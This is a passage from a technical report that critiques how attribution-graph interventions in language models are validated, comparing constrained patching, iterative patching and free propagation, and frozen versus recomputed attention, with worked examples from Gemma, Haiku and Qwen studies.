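| Layer 15 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The effect falls by 3.0 when the range reaches layer 13 and by 1.8 when it reaches layer 15. These drops exactly match the amounts the two layers were passing on. A single run with the range ending at layer 12 would give an effect of 5.4 but would not show where it came from.

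The sweep can't detect the later mediators in a chain. If the layer 13 mediator acted on the logit only through another feature in layer 16, clamping layer 13 would remove that whole route, so there would be no further drop at layer 16. The acronym graph contains such a chain, from "Analytics" to "say _A" to "say DA_" to "say DAG". A sweep would assign the chain's effect to the layer of its first link, so a drop there can't confirm the later links. The drop also can't distinguish the effect of "say _A" from that of other features in its layer.

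### Paths that run side by side

In some graphs, two groups of features appear to have little influence on each other. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and the graph for this prompt has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for saying a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the name to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

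Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" group and the "Michael Jordan" group separately. Each intervention strongly affected the logit but had a comparatively small effect on the other group, which they took as confirmation that the paths are parallel. Suppressing the intermediate "basketball discussion" group also strongly affected the logit.

Suppressing the features on "Michael Jordan" left the features on "sport" mostly intact, which is evidence for separate paths. The lack of an effect in the other direction was guaranteed, because attention only carries information forward through the text and "sport" comes after the name. Clamping also blocks any indirect influence inside the clamped range, and the fixed attention patterns block another route. The result therefore supports separate paths through the layers that were free to respond, and is weaker evidence about the other layers.

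The "Michael Jordan" group is also a mixture. It includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the patterns were clearer than in the 18-layer model. One path in the graph computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", which excites features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum, using features such as "~30" and "~59" for the inputs and "sum~92" for the result. The model combines the last digit with the estimate to get 95.

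The graph needs something like the lookup feature. A feature's preactivation is a sum of its inputs, so for any feature that reads the two numbers directly

$$h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)$$

where $h(x+y)$ is its preactivation on that problem. If the feature is active for both problems on the left, at least one value on the right must also exceed the threshold. A feature that recognized every way of making 5 would therefore also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The model has to combine the digits in an intermediate step, and an intervention can test that step only if the range ends before it.

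When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for either last digit, the whole last-digit path weakened, including the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95. The "sum~92" features mostly stayed active. Reversing "~30" or "~59" weakened the size estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path. These results are better evidence of separate paths than the basketball result, because word order doesn't guarantee either of them.

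With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. The same reasoning predicts 92 when "_9" is suppressed, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits. If each intervention had changed the 5 to one of the other nine digits at random, at least one of the two answers would have matched this pattern about 21% of the time. More importantly, both answers stayed in the nineties, as they should if the size estimate is intact. Reversing the lookup feature itself spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which also fits an intact size estimate.

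### Replacing Texas with California

Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit in Gemma-2 2B, an open model with 26 layers, using cross-layer transcoders. They found a group of Texas features by tracing the Dallas prompt, and California features by tracing a version of the prompt about Oakland. Then they multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the "Dallas" token and set the California features to 10 times their original value. If the California features were inactive on the Dallas prompt, their original value must come from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying zero by 10 would leave them inactive.

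They clamped layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. The model's five most likely next tokens changed like this:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

They print these probabilities with the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which is worded slightly differently from the one they describe tracing.

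The token "not" had the same probability in both runs, so it can serve as a reference. Relative to "not", Austin's logit fell by about 1.6 and Sacramento's rose by at least 2.1. The second figure is a lower bound because we know only that Sacramento's initial probability must have been 0.036 or less. The edit therefore did more than remove support for Austin. Its effect was probably partly to promote California in general, since the second-place token, "San", begins the names of several Californian cities but not of the capital.

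Intervening over this range could not test the link from Dallas to Texas, because the researchers set the Texas features themselves and the result would be the same whatever had activated them. It could also reveal little about features between Texas and Austin. A feature that reads the residual stream at layer 16 or earlier never receives the edit, and one in layers 17 to 21 receives it but can't pass on a response within the range. Only the MLP layers from 22 to 25 could respond freely.

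The public graph that Hanna and colleagues link for this prompt may not show which layers contain the experiment's intermediate features, because it uses per-layer rather than cross-layer transcoders. In that graph, the four features grouped as "capital cities / say a capital city" are in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21. If the cross-layer features are at similar depths, the experiment held nearly all of the capital-city step fixed, and the switch to Sacramento came mostly from the direct effects of the state features and whatever the last four MLP layers added.

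Hanna and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the state as an intermediate step. The experiment supports the claim that these features carry information about which state's capital to name. Testing whether the state is an intermediate step would require suppressing the Dallas features in a range of layers that ends before the Texas features, then checking whether both Texas and Austin weaken.

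Neuronpedia, a website for viewing features and steering models with them, has a related demonstration using the same question. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each edit removed one concept and left the other, which is good evidence about what the groups represent. The results don't establish that the "Texas" group acts before the "capital" group, because the model could give the same answers if both groups influenced the answer in parallel.

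### Choosing the range that works best

Ameisen and colleagues reported each acronym supernode at the end layer that suppressed the logit most. An obvious objection is that when the end layer is chosen this way, some range of layers will nearly always appear to work.

This is a serious problem for interpreting the size of the effects. In the invented sweep above, the reported effect under this rule would be 5.4, although other ranges gave as little as 0.6. Different supernodes also end up with different ranges, so a larger drop for one doesn't show that it matters more.

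The objection also applies to the direction of an effect. Suppose a group had no consistent influence on the logit, and each of four unrelated ranges was equally likely to raise or lower it. At least one range would lower it 94% of the time. Real ranges overlap heavily, so trying a dozen does not amount to a dozen independent attempts, but the reported direction is still weaker evidence than if the range had been chosen beforehand. A range in which the effect had the wrong sign can also go unreported under this rule.

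The objection applies less to the pattern across supernodes. The researchers selected ranges by their effect on the logit, not by whether "Digital" weakened "say D_" or "Analytics" weakened "say _A". Selecting for a low "DAG" logit does favor ranges in which the features supporting "DAG" weaken, so the pattern isn't fully independent of the selection. But the selection would not easily produce the right match between words and letters.

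Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because of the choice of layer, because they usually changed several features at once, and because they checked only the direction of the effects. They add that their graphs make much finer predictions, and that ideally one could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

One remedy is to give a control group the same freedom. Birardi and Paulo (2025) did this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* for 2,450 swaps between US states in Gemma-2 2B. For each swap, they could edit the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they searched for a better steering strength when the default failed. They counted a swap as successful if any attempt made the model name the new capital. The control used random features matched in number and layer,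 with three random draws per swap and a similar search over strengths.

The chosen features succeeded in 72.8% of swaps and the random ones in 0.7%, so searching for the best setting can't explain the result. On a smaller set of questions about company founders, the figures were 41.7% and 7.6%, so some random sets do succeed when a researcher searches hard enough. Birardi and Paulo let attention patterns change, so their numbers don't apply to constrained patching, but the same control would work there. In the acronym study, a researcher would find the best end layer for each random set of features from the same layers. Alternatively, the researcher could choose the range from the graph before running any interventions. For the "Analytics" features, that range would end at layer 12, just before the groups that mediate their effect.

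### A replication that stopped at direct effects

The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small and applied it to a task in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already studied this task, using interventions to identify MLP neurons that make years after the starting one more likely. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares transcoder features with those neurons but does not intervene on any features.

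Instead, the researchers traced one prompt, selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely logits, and calculated each feature's contribution to every possible year:

$$\text{attribution}(s, t) = a_s \sum_{\ell \ge \ell_s} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of year $t$. This adds up everything the feature contributes, up to the last layer, and gives later layers no chance to respond. It is what direct-effects patching would measure along the residual stream alone, apart from the final normalization. Since the formula uses only the feature's activation, its decoder vectors and the output weights, it can't reveal a difference between the transcoder's mechanism and the model's.

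Some results were puzzling. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" is in layer 8, and in ordinary text it responds most to the larger years in a passage. Yet its attributions favor years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another influential feature favors small numbers, which looks wrong for the task. Goodfire suggests the mismatch may arise because the calculation treats each feature in isolation.

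A constrained intervention could check this. If a researcher suppressed the layer 8 feature and clamped only that layer, the three MLP layers after it could still respond. If those layers normally adjust the feature's signal to the starting year, the change in the logits should depend on that year much more than the attributions do.

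## Interventions that let the network recompute

When constrained patching covers only the layer of a per-layer feature, it amounts to adding the feature's change to the running model once. When it covers a wider range of layers, letting the layers inside that range respond requires a different procedure.

Researchers use two kinds of intervention that let the network recompute, and they are easy to confuse. Iterative patching uses the transcoder to calculate how the layers respond, while free propagation uses the underlying model's own MLP layers.

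### The two algorithms

Ameisen and colleagues describe iterative patching in a short appendix, as a way to include a feature's effects inside the patching range. For a range from layer $p$ to layer $q$, it works roughly like this:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record the feature activations.
2. At layer $p$, give the chosen feature its new value and decode the layer's features into an MLP output.
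3. Carry the altered residual stream to the next layer and encode it with that layer's transcoder. Every feature there gets a new activation, and features that were inactive can switch on.
4. Decode those features into an MLP output and add it to the stream.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to layer $q$.
6. Put the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model and let the remaining layers run.

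The appendix doesn't cover the error terms. Leaving them out would change the output even if the researcher edited nothing, so it makes sense to add them back as constants, as the local replacement model does.

Free propagation is simpler, at least for a per-layer feature:

1. Choose the feature's new activation and decode the difference from the old one into a change $\Delta$, as before.
2. Run the underlying model and add $\Delta$ to that layer's MLP output.
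3. Let the model's own MLP layers compute everything after that, with attention patterns either held at their recorded values or recomputed.
4. Read off the logits. To see how later features changed, pass the new MLP inputs through the transcoders' encoders.

In these interventions, the transcoder supplies the edit and is used afterward to read feature activations. Its encoders may show that a later feature's activation fell, but nothing they compute goes back into the model.

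Free propagation therefore measures a total effect in the underlying model. Iterative patching measures a total effect in the replacement model, but only within the intervention range, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

Cross-layer features make free propagation awkward, because adding the change at only one layer leaves out the feature's contributions to later layers, and adding it at every layer risks double counting.

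### When the dictionary lacks a feature

The two procedures can disagree even when the transcoder's reconstruction is exact on the prompt. In the small network from earlier, feature $a$ excites $b$, both raise the output $y$, and $b$ keeps the backup $r$ switched off. On the prompt, $a = 2$, $b = 4$, $r = 0$ and $y = 10$. Suppose the transcoder for layer 3 has no feature for $r$. Since $r$ is inactive on the prompt, the reconstruction is exact and the error term is zero, so nothing in the graph would lead a researcher to suspect that a feature is missing.

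She sets $a$ to 0 and covers all three layers:

| Procedure | $b$ received by later layers | $r$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | 4 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Iterative patching, no feature for $r$ | 0 | missing | 0 | −10 |
| Iterative patching, complete dictionary | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| Free propagation | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 |

With the incomplete dictionary, iterative patching gives −10, the same result as clamping $r$ and letting $b$ respond. Anything the dictionary doesn't represent stays fixed during iterative patching, as if the researcher had clamped it.

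Ameisen and colleagues suggest that components inactive on the prompt might correct for an edit and dampen its effect, as later layers do in the Hydra effect. Iterative patching includes that correction only if the transcoder has suitable features and they cross their thresholds when they should. Free propagation includes it either way, because the model's real neurons do the computation. However, if no feature represents $r$, the researcher sees a total of −4, and her feature readout doesn't explain why it isn't −10.

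### How errors build up

The more common problem with iterative patching is that errors build up gradually. Each transcoder is an approximation, and each one after the first receives an input that earlier ones have already distorted. Ameisen and colleagues call this cascading errors.

The largest transcoders had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, measured on single layers with the model's real activations as input. During iterative patching, the transcoders instead receive activations from an edited run, which are partly built from their own earlier outputs. They were not trained on such inputs.

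Small errors in each layer's response can compound quickly. Suppose an edit changes the residual stream by one unit, and each MLP layer adds half of whatever change reaches it, so the change grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer. If the transcoders add 0.4 instead of 0.5, the factor is 1.4. The iterative run then has 93% of the true change after one layer, 71% after five, and 50% after ten.

Adding the error terms back doesn't fix this. They make the unedited run exact, but because they are constants, they contribute nothing to the change that the edit causes. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the underlying model, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later but much less well after several layers.

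Free propagation has no such cascade, but the edit itself still depends on the transcoder. If a decoder vector only partly matches the direction the model uses, the intervention will be weak or mixed.

### What circuit-tracer does by default

Hanna and colleagues write that their library performs Ameisen and colleagues' iterative patching by default, but they don't give an algorithm for it. Taken literally, the name means that transcoders re-encode and decode the features at each layer.

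Hanna and Ameisen used the same library to intervene on Qwen-3 models. Their description is closer to free propagation, since they add the decoded change to the output of the corresponding MLP during the model's forward pass. But they don't name a library mode in that passage, so we can't tell from it what the default does. The label "iterative patching" alone doesn't show whether transcoders computed the later layers.

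A user can test whether the library's default intervention behaves as free propagation. By default, the library's model object is a kind of TransformerLens model (TransformerLens is an older interpretability library), so it accepts arbitrary edits. The user can compute $\Delta$ for one feature, add it to the MLP output by hand, and compare the resulting logits with those from the library's own intervention, treating attention patterns and normalization denominators the same way in both runs. If the logits match to within rounding for several features, the default is behaving as free propagation. A larger difference means that something else in the computation has changed.

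### When to clamp and when to recompute

Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for validating a graph. One reason is the cascading errors. They also argue that interventions are usually meant to check the edges between features or supernodes, which is simpler when indirect effects are limited. They consider the iterative perturbation less precise because the edited features alter others, which alter still more.

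Cascading errors are an objection only to iterative patching, because free propagation doesn't repeatedly encode and decode. Indirect effects are a concern for both, because neither procedure shows which path an effect took.

But this argument leaves out a drawback of limiting indirect effects. The claims that can fail are about these effects, and clamping removes them within the clamped range.

One way to find out which feature carried the effect is to hold that feature still in an otherwise free run. When the run reaches B's layer, the researcher computes B's new activation and adds

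$$(z_B - z_B^{\text{new}})\,d_B$$

to the MLP output, where $z_B$ is B's activation on the untouched prompt and $d_B$ is its decoder vector. This cancels the change in B's contribution while the rest of the layer responds. In the small network, holding $b$ this way gives −2 and holding $r$ gives −10, a result that no clamped range of layers could produce. It relies on the transcoder being right about how much B contributes to the layer's output, which is a much smaller assumption than trusting it to compute every layer in the range.

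For a claim about behavior, the free run is the right test, because nothing clamps the model's layers in ordinary use. A prediction that suppressing certain features will stop a model from writing Spanish is about the total effect. If backup features bring the Spanish back, the prediction is wrong, however large the direct effect was. A constrained run that covers the backup features' layer would hide this failure, so it can at best supplement the free run.

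### Turning a Spanish sentence into English

Hanna and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on Gemma-2 2B, using per-layer transcoders. The prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which means "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". In the attribution graph, they found two groups of features on separate paths to the output, one for basketball and sports and the other for Spanish or non-English text.

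They set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values at every position except the start-of-sequence token, and kept doing so while the model generated text. The model then produced "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of its original continuation, "baloncesto en la NBA".

The first word alone would have been poor evidence of a switch to English, because "basket" is what the French call the sport. Ameisen and colleagues list it as the expected completion of the French version of this prompt. Only the words after it make the language clear. An attribution graph covers a single next token, so a claim about a sentence's language needs evidence from tokens the graph doesn't cover.

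Constrained patching can't easily produce continuations from an edited model, because it clamps features to recorded values, and none exist for words the model hasn't written yet. A researcher could record values from the unedited model's continuation, but the two texts soon differ. For example, if an edit switches the output from Spanish to English, the edited model might be processing "for" at a position where the unedited model was processing part of a Spanish phrase. Clamping to the unedited model's values there would push the output back toward Spanish.

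The generated words also affect what the model writes next. Once it has written "for the", it will probably continue in English whether or not the Spanish features are still suppressed. The open-ended run therefore combines the continuing effect of the edit with the effect of the text already written. That is fine for a claim about behavior, but a whole English sentence isn't evidence that the edit strongly affected every word in it.

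Hanna and colleagues do not specify what "original value" means for a new token, and the intervention's strength over the rest of the sentence depends on it. If it is the value the feature would have had at that token, the intervention fades as the text turns English, because the feature's value falls toward zero and so does −2 times that value. If it is a value carried over from the prompt, the intervention continues for the whole sentence.

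The language changed while the topic stayed on basketball, which supports the separate paths for language and content in the graph. But the example is only one pair of sampled continuations, and a model trained mostly on English might also switch to English if an edit simply disrupted its Spanish. Swapping in features for a third language, and getting text in that language, would rule out that explanation.

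### Holding the written text fixed

A researcher can separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the generated words by treating the words as a mediator. Hanna and Ameisen ran such an experiment on rhyming couplets, although they did not describe it that way.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen-3 models the first line of a couplet and edited the features for its rhyme at the end of that line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and set the features for a different rhyme to 7 times their values in another couplet. The model then wrote the second line freely. In the two largest models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40% of the lines ended in the new rhyme. These models normally succeed at rhyming only around 60% of the time, so the intervention worked fairly well. The experiment tests one edge in the graphs, from rhyme features in the first line to the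 last word of the second.

They wanted to know whether the models also plan backward, choosing the earlier words of the line to suit the rhyme. To find out, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model supply it both with and without steering:

| Earlier words of the line | Steered while choosing the last word | Not steered |
|---|---|---|
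| Written without steering | About as likely to give the new rhyme as with steered words | Original rhyme nearly 100% of the time |
| Written with steering | Total effect of steering | Original rhyme nearly 60% of the time |

The top left cell shows the direct effect of steering with the text held fixed, and the bottom right shows the indirect effect through the text. For the new rhyme, the direct effect is about as large as the total, so the words in between contributed little. Those words did make the original rhyme less likely, but its near-100% baseline is inflated because the researchers kept only couplets where the unsteered model had rhymed. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward to a rhyme but show little sign of planning backward from it.

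They found more signs of it over short phrases. They steered with features that promote a specific word before the model reaches it, using 100 openings of children's stories. Larger models more often wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night", instead of just inserting "night". The results were sensitive to steering strength, and few outputs contained the word, made sense *and* had adapted the surrounding text.

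### From a planned word to its article

In the accountant experiment from the start of this report, Hanna and Ameisen zeroed or multiplied the features for a planned word. The effect was larger when later features could respond. The prompts described 458 professions and objects, and almost all the effect was on the 105 that take "an", presumably because the model produces "a" by default, without relying on a planned word. The graph's path from "accountant" to "an" is therefore little guide to how the model produces "a", even though similar features are active when the planned word takes "a".

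As a control, they edited randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Zeroing these features sometimes made the results worse, but multiplying them did not improve the results. The second finding matters because they tested multiplication only on prompts the model had got wrong, where almost any disturbance might have seemed to help.

Freezing the other features also weakened the interventions on 360 prompts where the model has to choose "is" or "are", such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", though less than it had for "a" and "an". This pattern did not hold for "el" and "la" in Spanish, where the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to the models having few active features for the planned word on those prompts.

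The frozen run held all the other features fixed, so comparing against it doesn't show that the "say an" features in the graph carry the indirect effect. Freezing only the "say an" group and checking whether the effect shrinks by about as much would test that part of the path.

### Features shared by a group of answers

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) used a free run to test edges from features in a prompt to whole answers. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and grouped the answers by meaning and by which prompt features supported them. For each group, they picked one typical answer and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest direct attributions to it.

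They then scaled each feature's activation $h_f$ by

$$\Delta h_f = \epsilon\,h_f\,\text{sign}(a_f)$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's attribution to the typical answer and $\epsilon$ runs from −1 to 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ the supporting features double and the opposing ones drop to zero. At $\epsilon = -1$ it is the other way around. They decoded the change and added it to the layer's output alongside the real MLP output, at the exact position and layer of each feature. Their equation clamps neither later MLP layers nor attention patterns.

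Letting the network respond makes a real difference to what this experiment can show. If only direct effects could reach the output, the change in the typical answer's score would be proportional to

$$\sum_f a_f\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(a_f) = \epsilon \sum_f |a_f|$$

which always has the same sign as $\epsilon$. The intervention could not fail for that answer. In a free run it can, and Cho and colleagues also scored other answers from the same group, for which even the direct effect has no guaranteed sign.

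The attributions predict the direction of the steering effect, but weakly. Across nine settings of the grouping method, the correlation between steering strength and the group's score was between 0.20 and 0.39. It was between 0.10 and 0.23 when the features came from a random answer in the group, and close to zero when answers were grouped by meaning alone.

The response was also lopsided. With purely direct effects and frozen denominators, full amplification and full suppression would change the score by equal and opposite amounts. In the middle setting they did not:

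| Source of the features | $\epsilon = -1$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | Part that reverses with $\epsilon$ | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | −1.80 | +0.63 | 1.22 | −0.59 |
| Random answer from the group | −1.13 | +0.20 | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| Grouping by meaning only | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.45 |

The last two columns split each pair of results into half their difference, which is the part that reverses, and half their sum, which is the part that doesn't. The part that doesn't reverse is negative and of similar size in all three rows, so it probably has little to do with which features the researchers chose. The model had produced these answers without any edit and already favored them, so almost any large disturbance would tend to lower their scores. The part that reverses is the better estimate of what the features do for the answers, and by that measure the typical answer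 does nearly twice as well as a random one.

Some of the constant part could come from the transcoder's bias vector. The equation for the edit adds this vector once for every edited feature, although subtracting the old activations from the new ones should cancel it. If the code follows the equation as printed, each run contains a shift unrelated to the features.

One published example also shows why suppression and amplification need separate reporting. For a group of answers about production funding, amplifying the typical answer's features raised the score of other answers in the group by 0.598, compared with 0.068 for features from a random answer. Suppressing the typical answer's features lowered the score by 0.189, less than the 0.334 drop from suppressing the random answer's features. Cho and colleagues did not measure features between the prompt and the answer in either case, so the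 route of the effect is unknown.

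## Attention patterns held fixed or recomputed

Cho and colleagues let attention respond to their edits. Many circuit-tracing experiments hold attention patterns fixed, even when they let the MLP layers recompute. Tests that freeze attention include those by Ameisen and colleagues and the feature ablations and amplifications in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). Freezing the pattern blocks any effect an edit would have by changing attention, so both the graph and the test miss that effect.

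### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head at position $q$ gives a score to each position $k$ up to and including its own. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses the weights to add up information from those positions:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad o_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

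Here $x$ is the head's input from the residual stream, and the formula leaves out a constant scaling factor. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it moves from them. The weights $\alpha$ are the attention pattern.

A feature can affect the head through the query at position $q$, the key at position $k$, or the value at $k$. The query and key set the attention score between the two positions, and the value determines what information the head moves from $k$ to $q$. With frozen patterns, only the change in value has any effect.

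Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one position and 0.1 on a second. The first position holds 10 units of support for some logit and the second holds none, so the head contributes 9. A feature at the first position supplies 2 of the 10 units. It also adds 2.2 to that position's attention score, which is its entire lead over the second position. Without the feature, each position gets a weight of 0.5.

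| Run | Weight | Information | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed, attention frozen | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| Only the pattern changed | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | −4 |
| Feature removed, attention recomputed | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | −5 |

The frozen run misses most of the effect. The first two changes add up to −5.8 instead of −5 because they interact, as in the earlier product example. Subtracting the frozen run from the recomputed one gives −3.2, which also differs from the −4 that the pattern causes on its own.

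*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) measures how much of a steering effect is carried by attention patterns. The researchers steered the internal state of looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and then swapped only the attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input. One model, Ouro, answered 251 of 256 problems correctly with steering and none without it. The unsteered run got 248 right when given the steered patterns, while the steered run got none right when given the unsteered patterns. Freezing attention at the unsteered patterns would therefore have made steering appear to have no effect.

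In another looped model, the steered attention patterns raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the gain varied across models. These experiments also steered a whole state, so attention may account for much less of the effect when someone edits a few transcoder features.

### Copying a name

Ameisen and colleagues say that frozen attention makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the logit. It shows that the model copied the name from the earlier token, but not why it attended to that token.

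The usual explanation is induction, as in the earlier "Nathan" example. The "Sally" token carries the information that it followed "Aunt". The later head, at the second "Aunt", uses this information in its query-key computation, so the graph omits how the information affects where the head attends.

With attention frozen, suppressing the "Sally" features should lower the "Sally" logit, which would support the copying step. Suppressing the "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" should weaken the mark on "Sally", because an earlier head moves that information from "Aunt" to "Sally". But the later head's attention to "Sally" is frozen, so the logit should barely change, apart from any effect of "Aunt" on the information that head moves.

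When attention is recomputed, the weaker mark should lower the attention score for "Sally". The head should then attend more to other tokens, making "Sally" a less likely output. Recording the attention patterns as well as the logit would show whether the logit dropped for this reason.

The acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group" may have a similar gap. In that graph, "National" has very little influence on the "DAG" logit, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly on attention patterns. They don't report testing this, but one could do so by suppressing the word's features, once with attention patterns held fixed and once with them recomputed.

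### Choosing an answer

The other failure is on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features for "B" and for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't explain how the model chose B over A and C.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to respond to correct answers. In their proposed mechanism, information about the letter B reaches the "1945" token, where a "correct answer" feature also activates. The final position attends to tokens with active "correct answer" features, so it attends to "1945" and receives the information about the letter. Later heads then use that information to attend to the "B" token itself.

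If a researcher suppresses the "correct answer" features with attention frozen, the final position still attends to option B as much as before. The answer should stay "B" unless those features also contribute to the "B" logit through the information that attention heads move. Suppressing the "B" features should lower that logit, but this only tests whether the model copied the letter.

With attention recomputed, suppressing the "correct answer" features on "1945" should make the final position attend less to option B. Activating them on "1865" should make it attend more to option C and could change the answer. Either result would be evidence about how the model chooses, which the graph omits.

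### Tracing a score back to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. If we write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature activations $a$ times feature vectors $v$, a head's score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

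where $i$ runs over features at the query position and $j$ over features at the key position. Each term is the amount that one pair adds to the score. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For each edge they calculate a head loading, the part of the edge that a given head carries:

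$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $O_h V_h$ is the head's output-value map, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. This is difficult with transcoders because information can travel between layers through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the original prompt.

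An edge can still involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduced the number by training a model further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of an average edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions.

A large term in the attention score doesn't always have a large effect on the pattern. If a feature at the query position adds 2 to the score of every position, the attention weights don't change. Explaining why a head attended to one position can require explaining why it didn't attend to the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for the inhibitory effects involved. Their basic formula also leaves out position information that some models add inside the attention layer.

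### Editing only the query or the key

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the head scores suggested that the last "Aunt" token attends both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the query-key computations of heads with high loadings. The information available for those heads to move was unchanged, so the edit could act only through the attention patterns, the reverse of a frozen-attention test. As they steered the features negatively, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

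They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect a form of the Hydra effect, in which later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. Someone who steered only a few heads and let the rest recompute their patterns might have seen little change and wrongly rejected the mechanism. But freezing the other patterns exaggerates how much the intact model depends on the steered heads, just as clamping the backup $r$ did in the small network.

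The heads that carry the mark to "Sally" seem to match first names with the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", which is more than just attending one token back. Kamath and colleagues found this in the scores and don't describe an intervention on it.

An attention score can also depend on several independent matches. When the aunt is "Mary Sue", the query at the second "Mary" matches "Sue" as a token that followed "Mary" and, separately, as the name of an aunt or uncle. If a researcher suppressed one match and the model still predicted "Sue", the other match could be the reason.

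Kamath and colleagues ran similar checks on three more prompts:

- **Antonyms.** Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "small". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.
- **Multiple choice.** The relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's keys and, in some runs, added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which they take as support for the mechanism.
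- **Checking a statement.** Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku says "Yes", and for red it says "No". In both cases, features on "banana" feed the judgment, but different heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another does so when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed "Yes" to "No".

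These edits to queries and keys would have had no effect if the attention patterns had been frozen. The banana case is especially hard for an ordinary graph because nearly the same features lead to opposite answers, depending on which heads are active.

Kamath and colleagues tested individual prompts, and they don't expect a head to play only one role in other text. The multiple-choice explanation is also incomplete. "Correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error nodes hide how this happens.

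### Attention units as nodes

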